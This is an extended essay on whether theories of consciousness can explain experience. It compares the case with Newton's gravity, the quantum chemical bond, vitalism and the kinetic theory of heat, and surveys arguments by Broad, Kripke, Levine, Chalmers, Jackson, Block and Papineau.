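- Under global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. This explains the *attentional blink*, in which people watching a rapid stream of images miss a target that comes soon after another one, because the earlier target is occupying the workspace. But it doesn't explain why broadcasting should come with experience.
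- Under integrated information theory (IIT), a system has experience if its value of phi is above zero. Schurger and Graziano compare this to Newton's formula, because it relates two things without explaining why the relation holds.
- Under *higher-order thought theory*, a state is conscious when one represents oneself as being in it. A toothache is conscious, for example, when the sufferer represents themselves as having one. Again, it may be true that the two always go together, but we don't learn why.

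The exception, in their view, is Graziano's own attention schema theory, which instead tries to explain why people believe they have experience.

Some researchers describe their aims in a way that partly supports the charge. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) write that current theories all seek the mechanisms underlying experience, and that many look for what separates the processes that come with experience from those that don't. Even a complete account of that difference would tell us only when experience occurs. But GNWT is more than a law, because it includes a mechanism for how information gets into the workspace and adds a law only at the last step, to link the workspace to experience.

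Supporters of IIT have a stronger objection. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, agree that listing the brain activity that goes with experience isn't enough, and want a theory of what experience *is*. If experience is identical to something physical, as water is to H₂O, it may make no sense to ask why the two go together. Schurger and Graziano reply that scientists can examine water from the outside but have no such data about consciousness. That is a good reason to think an identity would be hard to establish, but not to think that an established identity would need further explanation.

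### Does Newton's law explain anything?

A law can explain what follows from it without explaining why it holds. Newton's law explains why the Moon stays in orbit, but it states that masses attract each other without explaining why. The attraction it describes has a definite strength and would produce the orbit if it were real, and astronomers could have found that its predictions didn't match their observations.

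Schurger and Graziano rely on dictionary definitions and deliberately stay out of the philosophical debate about explanation. But philosophers of science disagree about whether a law explains anything. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and circumstances. On this view, a law of consciousness could explain particular experiences. If broadcasting always brings experience, and a viewer's brain broadcast an image, it follows that the viewer experienced it. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept. Newton did this when he brought falling stones, the Moon, the planets and the tides under one law.

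James Woodward's test of an explanation is whether it lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Newton's law does this. For example, we can use it to calculate that a Moon twice as far away would take about 77 days to orbit the Earth. Wesley Salmon thought that explaining an event meant tracing the causal processes that lead to it, and by that standard Newton's critics were right to object that his law gave no such process. Researchers on consciousness have similar disagreements. Signorelli, Szczotka and Prentner (2021), in *Explanatory profiles of models of consciousness*, argue that models are hard to compare partly because their makers have different ideas of what a satisfactory explanation is.

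Einstein's theory also ends in a law. His equations specify how much curvature goes with a given amount of matter and energy, using the same constant G, which physicists still have to measure. They don't explain why matter curves spacetime. By Schurger and Graziano's definitions, that law is a description, as Newton's formula was. The explanation of the milk also ends in an unexplained law, unless someone explains why heat kills microorganisms. So GNWT can't be faulted just for ending in one. A better complaint, in the spirit of Levine's remarks on brute facts, is that it ends in the wrong place, since gravity seems to be basic and a brain isn't.

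The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a more radical lesson in *The Mysteries of Nature: How Deeply Hidden?* (2009). He thinks people naturally understand motion as one thing pushing another, and that early modern scientists hoped to explain the world in those terms. Newton showed that the world doesn't work that way. Motion had been the hard problem of its day, and in Chomsky's view scientists never got the kind of understanding they had wanted. They stopped asking for it and settled for intelligible theories of a world that may not itself be intelligible to us. On this view, a good theory of consciousness could leave us as puzzled about consciousness as Locke was about gravity.

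I would expect a defender of Huygens to answer that the demand never quite died, since Einstein eventually removed the action at a distance.

Chomsky could reply that curved spacetime is no easier to picture than attraction was. Physicists did get rid of the feature that Huygens found absurd, but only by adopting an idea that he would probably have found just as strange.

Newton's success is less encouraging for a proposed law of consciousness than it may look. He could separately measure the two things he was comparing, using clocks and pendulums to find how fast stones fall and telescopes to find the Moon's orbit. Schurger and Graziano point out that no known injury removes experience and leaves everything else intact. A measure that seems to track experience may instead be tracking attention or perception, which nearly always change along with it.

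IIT, for example, helped to inspire a technique for judging whether unresponsive patients are conscious, based on how complex their brain activity is. The technique could work well even if IIT were only a good theory of perception, because brain damage tends to impair perception and experience together. So theories of consciousness not only lack an account of why their proposed laws hold, but have also yet to pass anything like the Moon test.

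## Chemical bonds and life: two things once said to be beyond mechanical explanation

Newton's critics wanted a mechanism for gravity but got only a law. In the early twentieth century, some philosophers thought chemists and biologists might also have to settle for laws, because compounds and living things might follow laws of their own that nobody could work out from the laws governing their parts. Others went further and credited living things with a non-physical agent. Scientists have since explained chemical bonds and much of life without such laws or agents. Some philosophers conclude that experience will be explained the same way, an inference that depends on how alike the cases are.

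### Broad's archangel

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad contrasted *mechanistic* explanation with *emergence*. A clock can be explained mechanistically because someone who had never seen one could predict how it will behave from a description of its parts and the general laws of mechanics. An emergent property also depends entirely on a thing's parts and their arrangement, so anything with the same parts in the same arrangement has it. But nobody could deduce it, even from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other combinations.

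Broad pointed out that knowing the parts of a whole is never enough to predict what it will do, because we also need a rule for how the parts combine. Suppose one tap on its own puts ten litres a minute into a tank and another puts in five. Together they may put in less than fifteen if they share a pipe and slow each other down. Physicists had a simple rule for forces, which they had checked in many kinds of system, but chemists had nothing like it. Broad wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to examine it, and that studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would not help.

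Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemical properties are emergent, he argued, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample, so the obstacle would not just be that the calculations are hard. Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergence, but he also called the mechanistic view "a magnificent ideal" and left it to scientists to find out which was true.

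### How Heitler and London derived a chemical bond

A hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron, whose charges cancel, so it was puzzling that two of these neutral atoms should stick together as a molecule, H₂. In 1916 the chemist G. N. Lewis proposed that the atoms share a pair of electrons, but he could say nothing about the forces involved, as Esposito and Naddeo (2013) explain in *The Genesis of the Quantum Theory of the Chemical Bond*.

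In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which physicists could solve exactly for the hydrogen atom. The solution is a *wave function*, which assigns a number to each point in space. The square of that number gives the probability of finding the electron near that point. For hydrogen, the wave function is largest at the proton and fades with distance. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London combined two of these functions, one centred on each proton, into an approximate wave function for the hydrogen molecule.

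Suppose first that each electron stays with its own proton. As the atoms approach, each proton also attracts the other atom's electron, but the two electrons repel each other, as do the two protons, and these effects nearly cancel. Pulling the atoms apart again would take only about half an electronvolt (eV, a unit of energy suited to atoms), roughly a ninth of the actual amount.

Heitler and London's main step was to take account of the fact that electrons are exactly alike. Call the electrons 1 and 2 and the protons A and B. The arrangement with electron 1 at A and electron 2 at B has the same standing as the arrangement with the electrons swapped, so the wave function has to include both. There are two ways to combine them:

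ψ = φA(1)φB(2) ± φA(2)φB(1)

Here φA(1) is the hydrogen-atom function for electron 1 around proton A, and likewise for the others. With the plus sign, the two arrangements reinforce each other between the protons, so the electrons are more likely to be there. With the minus sign, they tend to cancel there, so the electrons are more likely to be on the outside. Electrons with opposite *spins* (a quantum property with two possible values) can combine with the plus sign, but electrons with the same spin must take the minus sign. Da Silva, Vieira and colleagues (2025) show in *Screening in the Heitler-London Model* that with the plus sign, the energy has a minimum at a definite distance between the atoms, so a molecule forms. With the minus sign, the energy is lowest when the atoms are infinitely far apart.

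The energy, compared with that of two separate atoms, is

E = (C ± X) / (1 ± S²)

where C is the energy when each electron stays with its own proton, X is the extra energy from swapping them, and S measures how much the two functions overlap. When the protons are 0.87 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), C is −0.45 eV, X is −4.19 eV and S² is 0.47. The plus sign gives −4.64/1.47, or −3.16 eV, so the molecule has less energy than the separate atoms. The minus sign gives 3.74/0.53, or about +7 eV, and the atoms repel each other. Nearly all of the binding comes from the swap.

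| | Energy needed to separate the atoms | Distance between the protons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each electron stays with its own proton | 0.53 eV | 0.99 Å |
| Heitler and London's wave function | 3.16 eV | 0.87 Å |
| Measured | 4.74 eV | 0.74 Å |

Heitler and London's method accounts for two thirds of the binding energy and makes the bond about 17% too long. They only estimated the hardest part of the calculation, and the figures in the table rely on Yoshikatsu Sugiura's exact evaluation some months later. Much of the remaining error came from using the wave functions of isolated atoms unchanged. In 1928 S. C. Wang let the wave functions contract as the atoms came together, which raised the calculated binding energy to 3.76 eV. According to *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding* (Schmidt, Ivanic and Ruedenberg, 2014), Hubert James and Albert Coolidge came within 0.6 kilocalories per mole,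 or about 0.03 eV, of the binding energy in 1933.

Heitler and London also showed why two helium atoms don't bond. Each atom has two electrons with opposite spins, and the *exclusion principle*, which forbids two electrons from being in the same state, rules out the combination that would hold the atoms together. Chemists had long known that hydrogen forms molecules and helium doesn't, and they could now derive this from quantum mechanics.

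### What Broad got wrong, and what he got right

The calculation starts from the hydrogen atom, the electrical forces, Schrödinger's equation and the rule for identical electrons, and nobody has to examine hydrogen gas first. Schmidt and colleagues write that every sufficiently accurate quantum mechanical calculation for a molecule has yielded bonds. Nobody has needed a special law for silver chloride or any other compound.

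Broad was right that we can't predict a whole just by studying its parts in isolation. Heitler and London borrowed the idea of swapping identical electrons from Werner Heisenberg's theory of the helium atom. They could not have learned it from a lone hydrogen atom, which has only one electron. But Broad's definition of mechanism allows the use of what happens in simpler wholes, so the derivation still counts as mechanistic. The theory he found plausible was wrong to expect a separate law for every compound, because one law covers them all.

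The explanation is still less intuitive than that of a clock, where we can follow each wheel as it pushes the next. Physicists in the 1930s agreed that the bond followed from the equations but disagreed about what caused it. Some attributed it to "exchange forces", others to the attraction between the protons and the electrons gathered between them. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the bond is driven by a fall in the electrons' kinetic energy when they can spread over more than one atom, even though the finished molecule has more kinetic energy than the separate atoms. So physicists had a theory that met the third condition, that the process would yield the target, decades before they agreed on how to make the result intuitive.

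Lamarck could have stated natural selection in the concepts he already had, but Broad could not have stated Heitler and London's explanation of the chemical bond in 1925, because Schrödinger's equation did not yet exist. Broad could say that a successful theory would have to let us deduce a compound's properties from something more general, but he had no way of knowing how it would do so.

### The smell of ammonia

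Broad also made a claim about his archangel that did not depend on chemical properties being emergent. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could work out that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom and that it dissolves readily in water. It could also predict how the gas would affect the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But Broad thought it could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, or what the smell would be like, unless it had smelled ammonia or someone had told it.

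Heitler and London's success does not undermine this claim, because Broad had already granted the archangel all of chemistry. He deliberately distinguished how things behave, such as whether they dissolve or digest, from what he called pure qualities, such as red and hot. He did not expect to settle whether differences in behaviour were irreducible, but he thought he had shown that the qualities were. He concluded that a complete science would need extra laws connecting arrangements of particles with smells and colours.

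However, he offered little argument that the archangel would fail. He mostly relied on readers to agree once they had pictured the case, as people who make the zombie argument do.

### Driesch's divided embryos

*Vitalism* is the view that living things depend on something that no arrangement of non-living matter could supply. Its best-known defender in Broad's day was the German biologist Hans Driesch, who had experimental evidence for it.

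In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of two-cell frog embryos with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. He took this as a sign that an embryo works like a machine whose parts have fixed jobs from the start. In 1891 Driesch shook two-cell sea-urchin embryos until the cells separated. He expected half-larvae too, but a single cell could grow into a complete larva, only smaller than usual.

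Driesch argued that no machine could do this. A machine works because it has different parts in different places, so if someone cuts it in two, each piece lacks what the other has. He inferred that something non-mechanical directs an embryo's growth, and he called it *entelechy*, a word he took from Aristotle. He held that entelechy has no position in space and supplies no energy, but guides growth by holding back some chemical changes and allowing others.

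The entelechy does badly on the four conditions for a well-formed explanation. Driesch had a clear target, but nothing he said about the entelechy would let anyone predict that half an embryo makes a whole larva rather than, say, two heads. The entelechy produces whole larvae because he introduced it to do that, much as the magician "makes it happen that way".

Broad found the theory unsatisfactory for related reasons. Chemists can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change, but nobody can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse and see which one then behaves as if alive. He also saw a gap in Driesch's argument. Even the smallest piece an experimenter can cut from an embryo might contain an enormous number of similar, very complex microscopic structures, so a piece of the machine might contain everything the whole contained.

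Biologists later found such structures. Before a cell divides it copies its DNA, and each new cell receives a full set. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 model of DNA made it clear how this could work, because each of the molecule's two strands determines the other. A cell that Driesch had shaken loose therefore still had complete instructions. Biologists also learned that cells follow different parts of these instructions because genes are switched on and off by substances spread unevenly through the egg and by chemical signals between neighbouring cells. A cell that has lost its neighbour no longer receives those signals, so it develops differently.

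This also explains why part of an embryo can't always develop into a whole animal. A sea urchin egg's first two divisions run from top to bottom, like the cuts that quarter an apple, so each of the four cells gets material from both ends. The third division runs crosswise. When the Swedish biologist Sven Hörstadius separated the top and bottom halves of an embryo after that division, the top half usually became a hollow ball of cells with no gut. The uneven distribution of materials gives us a reason to expect this result, while the idea of an entelechy does not.

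Unlike the chemical bond, life could be explained without a new basic law of nature. Driesch went wrong by assuming he knew what every possible machine was like.

### The argument from failed imagination

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses vitalism against the hard problem in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*. He imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are only the easy problems of life. The hard problem, the vitalist says, is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. The vitalist sounds foolish, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing things of this kind. Dennett thinks Chalmers makes the same mistake, and calls the division into easy and hard problems a "major misdirector of attention". In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018),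 he still described the hard problem as "a chimera".

Patricia and Paul Churchland, philosophers who think neuroscience will transform how we understand the mind, draw similar comparisons. Paul Churchland imagines a nineteenth-century philosopher insisting that a theory of electromagnetic waves would leave out luminescence, the shining of light itself. Patricia Churchland compares consciousness with heat, and objects that the case for treating consciousness as a special problem is an argument from ignorance. Our inability to imagine how neurons could produce experience is a fact about us and our present science, so it doesn't show that neurons couldn't produce it.

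This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that something has no mechanical explanation because they can't conceive of one. Kant thought a mechanical account of a blade of grass was beyond human hope, and Driesch thought no machine could survive being cut in half. Both were very able, and neither foresaw the explanations that came later. But the argument doesn't show that consciousness has a similar explanation, because that would require the cases to be alike in the relevant way.

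### Was there ever a hard problem of life?

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers denies that the problems of life and consciousness are alike. Vitalists asked how a merely physical system could reproduce, adapt and repair itself. These are functions, so explaining how organisms perform them answers the question. He claims that nobody asked why these functions came with life, so there was never a hard problem of life, "even for vitalists". He also notes that Dennett's vitalist is imaginary.

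Chalmers gives a similar reply about light. Churchland's philosopher appeals to light's visibility, to a blind scientist who has never seen it, and to an imagined universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers argues that all three appeals are about the experience of seeing. Physicists could reasonably leave that experience for someone else to explain, but a theory of consciousness has to explain it.

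The philosopher Brian Garrett disputes the historical claim in this reply. In *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (2006), he argues that the comparison between vitalism and the hard problem does have merit, and that we should be sceptical. Chalmers's "never" is a strong word to use of several centuries of writers.

Some prominent cases still support Chalmers. Driesch asked how half an embryo makes a whole larva, which is a question about what embryos do. The physicist Lord Kelvin doubted that a "fortuitous concourse of atoms" could produce the growth of plants from a single seed, and credited living things with a power to direct the motion of particles. His doubt about plant growth also concerned a function. Kelvin's other example was free will, where he did appeal to consciousness, but Chalmers expressly sets consciousness aside when he discusses life.

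Broad gives the most useful evidence that life looked like a set of functions even before biologists had explained them. Dennett could say that it looks that way only in hindsight, but in 1925, before molecular biology, Broad described living bodies as things that maintain themselves through chemical change, recover from injury and produce others like themselves. He took seriously the idea that this behaviour might be emergent, but he still classed it as behaviour, and he put the smell of ammonia in a different category. This is very close to the distinction Chalmers drew seventy years later, even though Broad believed that both life and smell might be irreducible.

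Garrett's conclusion is easier to defend if the likeness is in how people reasoned. Driesch relied on a general principle, not just on his own bafflement. The principle was that a machine can't survive division, which seemed to follow from what a machine is. Chalmers also relies on a general principle, that explaining a function never by itself explains the experience that accompanies it. Driesch's example shows that such a principle can seem obvious and still be false.

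But critics refuted Driesch by describing a system that breaks his rule, and nobody has yet described a brain process that everyone agrees would break Chalmers's. Dennett answers that if we take away the functions, nothing is left to explain. Chalmers replies with a comparison he credits to the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing of the colour is left, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience may be more than functions even if it can't exist without them.

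The Churchlands' point also needs a qualification, because long failure by able people is some evidence of impossibility, though it is weak. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual-motion machines or for squaring the circle. Many people had failed at both, and both were in fact impossible. Nobody proved this for the circle until 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann showed that the construction could not be done with a ruler and compasses. Colin McGinn has tried to give a comparable argument about consciousness, based on how human minds form concepts.

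The explanations of the chemical bond and the embryo also allow a deduction, at least in outline. Given the equations, hydrogen atoms must bond, and given the copied DNA and the signals, a separated cell can make a whole larva. Broad and Chalmers both assume that a theory of experience would have to allow such a deduction too, so that an archangel could work out the smell of ammonia from the state of someone's nose and brain. If scientists sometimes accept explanations that don't allow one, the archangel's ignorance of the smell would matter less.

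## Heat and molecular motion: does an explanation have to let us deduce the result?

Philosophers who think that experience is physical often compare it with heat. People knew heat by how it feels and what it does, and physicists later concluded that it is the motion of molecules. This was controversial at first. According to *Heat vs. Motion*, the rival view was that heat is a fluid called caloric, which flows from hot objects to cold ones. For a simple gas, a few lines of algebra connect heat with motion and make it fairly easy to see what physicists deduced and what they had to add.

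### Bouncing molecules

An *ideal gas* is one whose molecules are tiny and don't attract each other. Suppose N of them, each of mass m, fly around in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule that hits the right-hand wall at speed v bounces straight back, so its momentum changes by 2mv. It hits that wall again after travelling 2L, which takes a time of 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is therefore

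2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L.

Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure from one molecule, mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box. Here v is the speed in only one of the three directions in which a molecule can move. On average, each direction accounts for a third of the kinetic energy (½mv² for each direction), so mv² averages two thirds of K, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. For all N molecules together, the pressure p is given by

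pV = (2/3)NK.

This equation comes from mechanics and doesn't mention temperature. Experiments with thermometers led to another one,

pV = NkT,

where T is the temperature in kelvin, counted from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two right-hand sides must be equal, so

K = (3/2)kT.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the mean kinetic energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, which is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that much energy travels at about 500 metres a second.

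The derivation explains why a heated gas expands. Suppose a sliding piston closes a cylinder of gas, with the atmosphere pressing on the other side. Heating the gas makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the piston harder and more often and drive it outwards. As the space grows, each molecule takes longer to return to the piston, so the pressure inside falls until it again equals atmospheric pressure. Warming the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises K by 10%, so the volume also grows by 10%.

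However, K = (3/2)kT doesn't establish that temperature *is* the motion. The equation would also hold if temperature were a separate property that always accompanied the motion in that proportion. Nor can the derivation explain the thermometer law, pV = NkT, since it uses that law as a premise. If we instead identify the temperature of a gas with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, measured in different units, then the law follows from mechanics, and there is no further question of why the motion comes with a temperature.

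We identify the temperature of a gas with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules because that energy does what temperature does. Bodies in contact end up at the same temperature, and when fast molecules collide with slow ones, the fast ones lose energy, on average, until the mean energies are equal. The argument's two premises are that temperature is whatever plays this role and that mean kinetic energy plays it in a gas. Arguably anyone who understands the word "temperature" knows the first premise, but physicists had to discover the second.

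"Heat is the motion of molecules" is philosophers' shorthand, and it doesn't hold for everything. Light inside a hot, empty oven has a temperature but contains no molecules, and physicists now use "heat" for energy passing from one body to another. The shorthand is good enough for the arguments below.

### Kripke: pain and the feeling of pain

In the 1950s and 1960s some philosophers proposed that experiences are brain states, just as heat is molecular motion. Their stock example was that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Block, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), calls this example "neurologically ridiculous", so it is best read as a placeholder for whatever state neuroscientists find. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), the identity theorists thought identifying experiences with brain states was no more problematic than identifying lightning with an electrical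 discharge. They also thought that all such identities were *contingent*, meaning that they are true but might have been false.

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1972) that identities such as that of heat and molecular motion can't be contingent. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but he might not have, so "the inventor of bifocals" could have described someone else. "Franklin", however, refers to that man even when we discuss what might have happened to him. Kripke called a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation a *rigid designator*, and he thought "heat" and "pain" were terms of this kind. If heat and the motion of molecules are one thing, then neither can occur without the other in any possible situation.

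Yet we seem able to imagine heat without the motion of molecules. According to Kripke, we are really imagining something else that gives people the feeling of heat, and that thing would not be heat. We can make this correction because heat is distinct from the feeling it causes in us.

We also seem able to imagine pain without any C-fibres firing. To correct this impression in the same way, we would have to say that we are imagining something that only feels like pain. But anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that the impression can't be corrected this way, and that it is a reason to think pain is not identical to C-fibre firing.

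The weak point is the step from what seems possible to what is possible. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. It isn't, and because arithmetic couldn't have been different, it could never have been prime, even though that seemed possible. A defender of the pain identity can say that we are making a similar mistake about pain, and Levine grants that a materialist can "stand pat" on that reply. But a calculation corrected Mersenne's mistake, and it is unclear what would correct a mistake about pain.

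### Levine: what the pain identity leaves out

Levine thought the explanatory gap was why the impression persists for pain but not for heat. He argued that before anyone knew what heat was, people understood it only as something with certain causes and effects. Once physics explains how molecular motion has those effects, we can't seriously imagine it having them without being heat.

With pain, the feeling is left unexplained, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres fits that feeling better than it would fit another. Levine makes the same point with colour. Given full physical accounts of what happens when someone looks at a ripe apple and at a cucumber, we can imagine the cucumber's account going with the experience of red as easily as the apple's. As long as the link between brain and feeling seems arbitrary in this way, we will be able to imagine one without the other.

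Functionalists identify pain with any state that has the right causes and effects, whatever it is made of, rather than with C-fibre firing. Levine replies with Block's example, in which the whole population of China is organised to satisfy the functional description of being in pain. We can doubt that China would then be in pain, so the feeling still seems to be something beyond the functional description.

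The gap is also why Levine saw no way to settle whether his hydraulic aliens feel pain. If we knew which properties of C-fibre firing make it hurt, we could check whether the aliens' valves had them too. Unlike Chalmers, Levine didn't infer from the gap that pain is non-physical.

### An ideal reasoner

Levine admitted that he had no exact account of what makes a connection intelligible. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, propose one. To explain something *reductively*, in terms of lower-level physical facts, is to give an account from which an ideal reasoner could deduce it with no further observation. The reasoner has unlimited memory and patience, understands our concepts, and knows:

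1. all the facts and laws of microphysics;
2. all the facts about who has which experiences;
3. that the world contains nothing beyond what these facts require;
4. which person the reasoner is, and what time it is.

Chalmers and Jackson argue that this is enough to work out that water is H₂O, that it covers much of the planet and that heat is the motion of molecules. The reasoner could calculate how every large object is built, how it behaves and how it looks and feels to people, and that would settle whether something is water. They include the facts about experience because deciding what counts as hot may depend on what feels hot. On their view, consciousness has a reductive explanation if and only if the reasoner could deduce those facts from the other three items.

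Nobody can define "water" in terms of particles, but Chalmers and Jackson argue that the deduction doesn't need a definition. They use the kind of example Edmund Gettier made famous. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most readers see that it isn't knowledge. Philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge, but they can apply the concept once they have the details of a case.

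Chalmers and Jackson drew different lessons about consciousness from the requirement that an explanation let us deduce the result. According to Thomas Polger, Chalmers thinks physicalism is false because we cannot deduce experience from physical facts. By 1998, Jackson had rejected the contrast between experience and water, and held that physicalists must show that both can be deduced by analysing the concepts.

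### Ghost heat

In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that even explanations of water and heat fail this test. If so, failing it can't be what is wrong with explanations of experience. Chalmers and Jackson quote and answer their main arguments.

In one thought experiment, a woman who has never heard of molecules receives a complete physical theory and a description of boiling water in terms of particles. Block and Stalnaker say she can't deduce that the description is of boiling, because for all she knows, the liquid in her own kettle is something else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only the information about where she is in the world described.

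Block and Stalnaker also imagine a world whose physics is the same as ours but which contains "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does. That world would have two kinds of heat, so physics alone doesn't imply that heat is molecular motion. They say we reject ghost heat because a world without it is simpler, which is a judgement rather than a deduction. Chalmers and Jackson agree that we use simplicity to discover what the world contains, but they reply that the person making the deduction already knows it contains nothing extra.

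A more general worry is that our verdicts about imaginary cases depend on the science we have absorbed as well as on our concepts. When mineralogists found that "jade" covered two different minerals, people decided that there were two sorts of jade, but they might have decided otherwise. Chalmers and Jackson respond that the reasoner either already knows any background fact we rely on or can work it out from what they know. They concede that some concepts are vague enough to leave a choice, but think this is rare.

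Chalmers and Jackson's replies to the first two arguments work, but they make the test easier to pass. The same three additions, about place, experience and completeness, could be made for any target. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* goes further, arguing that the reasoner needs principles linking particles to everyday objects, and that Chalmers and Jackson can't supply these without making their claim trivial.

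Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, looks for a gap one step earlier, between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up. Broad had similarly said that we always need a rule for how parts combine. Even weight needs such a rule, because a hydrogen molecule is lighter than its two separate atoms by about two parts in a billion, owing to the energy released when the bond forms. No one could have learned that by reflecting on the concept of a whole. Chalmers and Jackson allow for this by letting the reasoner's physics include the rules of combination.

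So strict deduction from particles alone may fail for almost everything, but heat and pain would still differ. Chemists get from particles to water using general rules that they also use for every other compound. A rule taking us from C-fibres to pain would be about pain, and we would add it only because we couldn't derive pain without it. Block and Stalnaker can answer that simplicity is also a general rule, and that it favours identifying pain with a brain state over adding pain to the world as something separate.

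### Identities that nobody explains

That answer raises the question of whether an explanation can end with an identity. Block and Stalnaker wrote that "identities don't have explanations". Once we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why he was.

Chalmers and Jackson agree that it sounds odd to ask why an identity holds, but they distinguish explaining an identity from deducing it. Someone who knew that a man born Samuel Clemens had published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain" could deduce that Twain was Clemens. The identity of heat and molecular motion can also be deduced from facts that don't mention it. On the view they are criticising, the identity of pain and C-fibre firing couldn't be deduced from other facts. Scientists would infer it from the fact that the two always occur together, and then use it to deduce who is in pain. A dualist could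 make the same deductions from a basic law linking the two. The identity theorist would believe in fewer things than the dualist but would explain no more, so the explanatory gap "might be bridged, but it would not be closed".

The philosopher David Papineau thinks there is no explanatory gap to close. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, he says that scientific investigation, not reflection on concepts, will have to establish which identities hold between experiences and brain states. He thinks these identities seem to leave something out because we have an intuitive conviction that dualism is true. He traces that conviction to how we think about our experiences, which we do by having them or by recreating them in imagination. When we think of pain as pain, we call up a faint version of it, and when we think of C-fibres we don't, so the neuroscientist's description seems to leave the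 pain out. In a sense it does, but it can still be a description of pain.

Block's position lies between these two. He agrees that no identity has an explanation, but thinks we are entitled to ask how one *could* be true. Someone who heard before Einstein that mass is energy could not have seen how the two concepts might pick out the same thing, and Block thinks we are in that position with brain states and experiences. His partial answer is that we can think of one state in two ways. A doctor can think of a patient's cramp as a muscle contraction, while the patient thinks of it by attending to how it feels. Someone could likewise think of the *feeling* of the cramp either as a brain state or by having it, and these would be two concepts of one state. Block admits that this doesn't tell us which scientific concept picks out the same state as the felt one, or how the two come to do so.

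The appeal to two concepts weakens Kripke's argument. If we think about a feeling and a brain state through separate concepts, we should expect to be able to imagine one without the other, whether or not they are the same. But because we would expect this either way, the appeal isn't evidence that they are the same. Papineau's account of the dualist intuition has a similar limit, since people might have the intuition for the reason he gives and still be right.

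### What evidence could establish an identity

Constant correlation isn't enough to establish identity, because thunder always accompanies lightning and isn't lightning. The usual positive argument is about causes. Someone touches a hot pan, feels pain and lets go. If physiologists could trace the hand's movement back through muscles, nerves and brain, and found sufficient physical causes at every stage, then either the pain is one of those causes, or it has no effect on the hand, or the movement has two separate and sufficient causes every time.

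The argument needs the premise that physical events always have sufficient physical causes. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, notes that scientists long allowed for non-physical causes, including vital and mental forces. They gave up on mental forces only in the middle of the twentieth century, when they understood in detail how neurons work electrically and chemically. So the premise rests on evidence. A dualist can still avoid the conclusion by denying that pain has any effects, but that is hard to believe because pain seems to make people complain.

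Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that pain is *some* physical state. It leaves open whether that state is the firing of C-fibres or something broader that aliens with hydraulic brains might share.

Predictions helped support the claim that heat is molecular motion. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell worked out from the motion of molecules that the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flowing, should not depend on its pressure. This surprised him, since one would expect a thin gas to resist less. He and his wife Katherine later tested the prediction, and it held over a wide range of pressures. An identity between pain and a brain state could gain support in a similar way if details of the brain state predicted features of pain that nobody had noticed. Integrated information theory, which also claims an identity, aims to predict the structure of an experience from the structure of a physical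 system.

Such predictions could show that one brain state is a better candidate for pain than another. But they could not show that pain is identical to that state rather than just tied to it by a law, because the same predictions could follow from a law. Only simplicity and the argument from causes can help decide between identity and a law.

The form of a finished theory therefore depends on who is right about deduction. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, either experience is a matter of functions, so that describing the mechanism is enough, or the theory has to include something basic that connects brains with experiences. If Block and Stalnaker are right, a theory can end with an identity, which scientists accept because it makes better sense of the evidence than its rivals. Papineau's theory would also end with an identity, along with a psychological account of why people find that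 identity hard to believe.

The philosophers involved still disagree. Block published further replies to Jackson and Levine in 2019, twenty years after his paper with Stalnaker. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine has come to doubt that physicalism can meet the demand for an explanation. He now leans towards a strong form of emergence, in which a subject's relation to its experience is a basic feature of the world.

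## Basic laws linking brain and experience, with colour as the test

If nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts, a theory of consciousness must contain more than those facts. In his 1995 paper on the hard problem, Chalmers proposed that it should contain *psychophysical laws*, basic laws that connect physical processes with experiences. He suggested three principles as a start. One concerns the structure of experience, which researchers can study by asking people to rate how similar two colours look.

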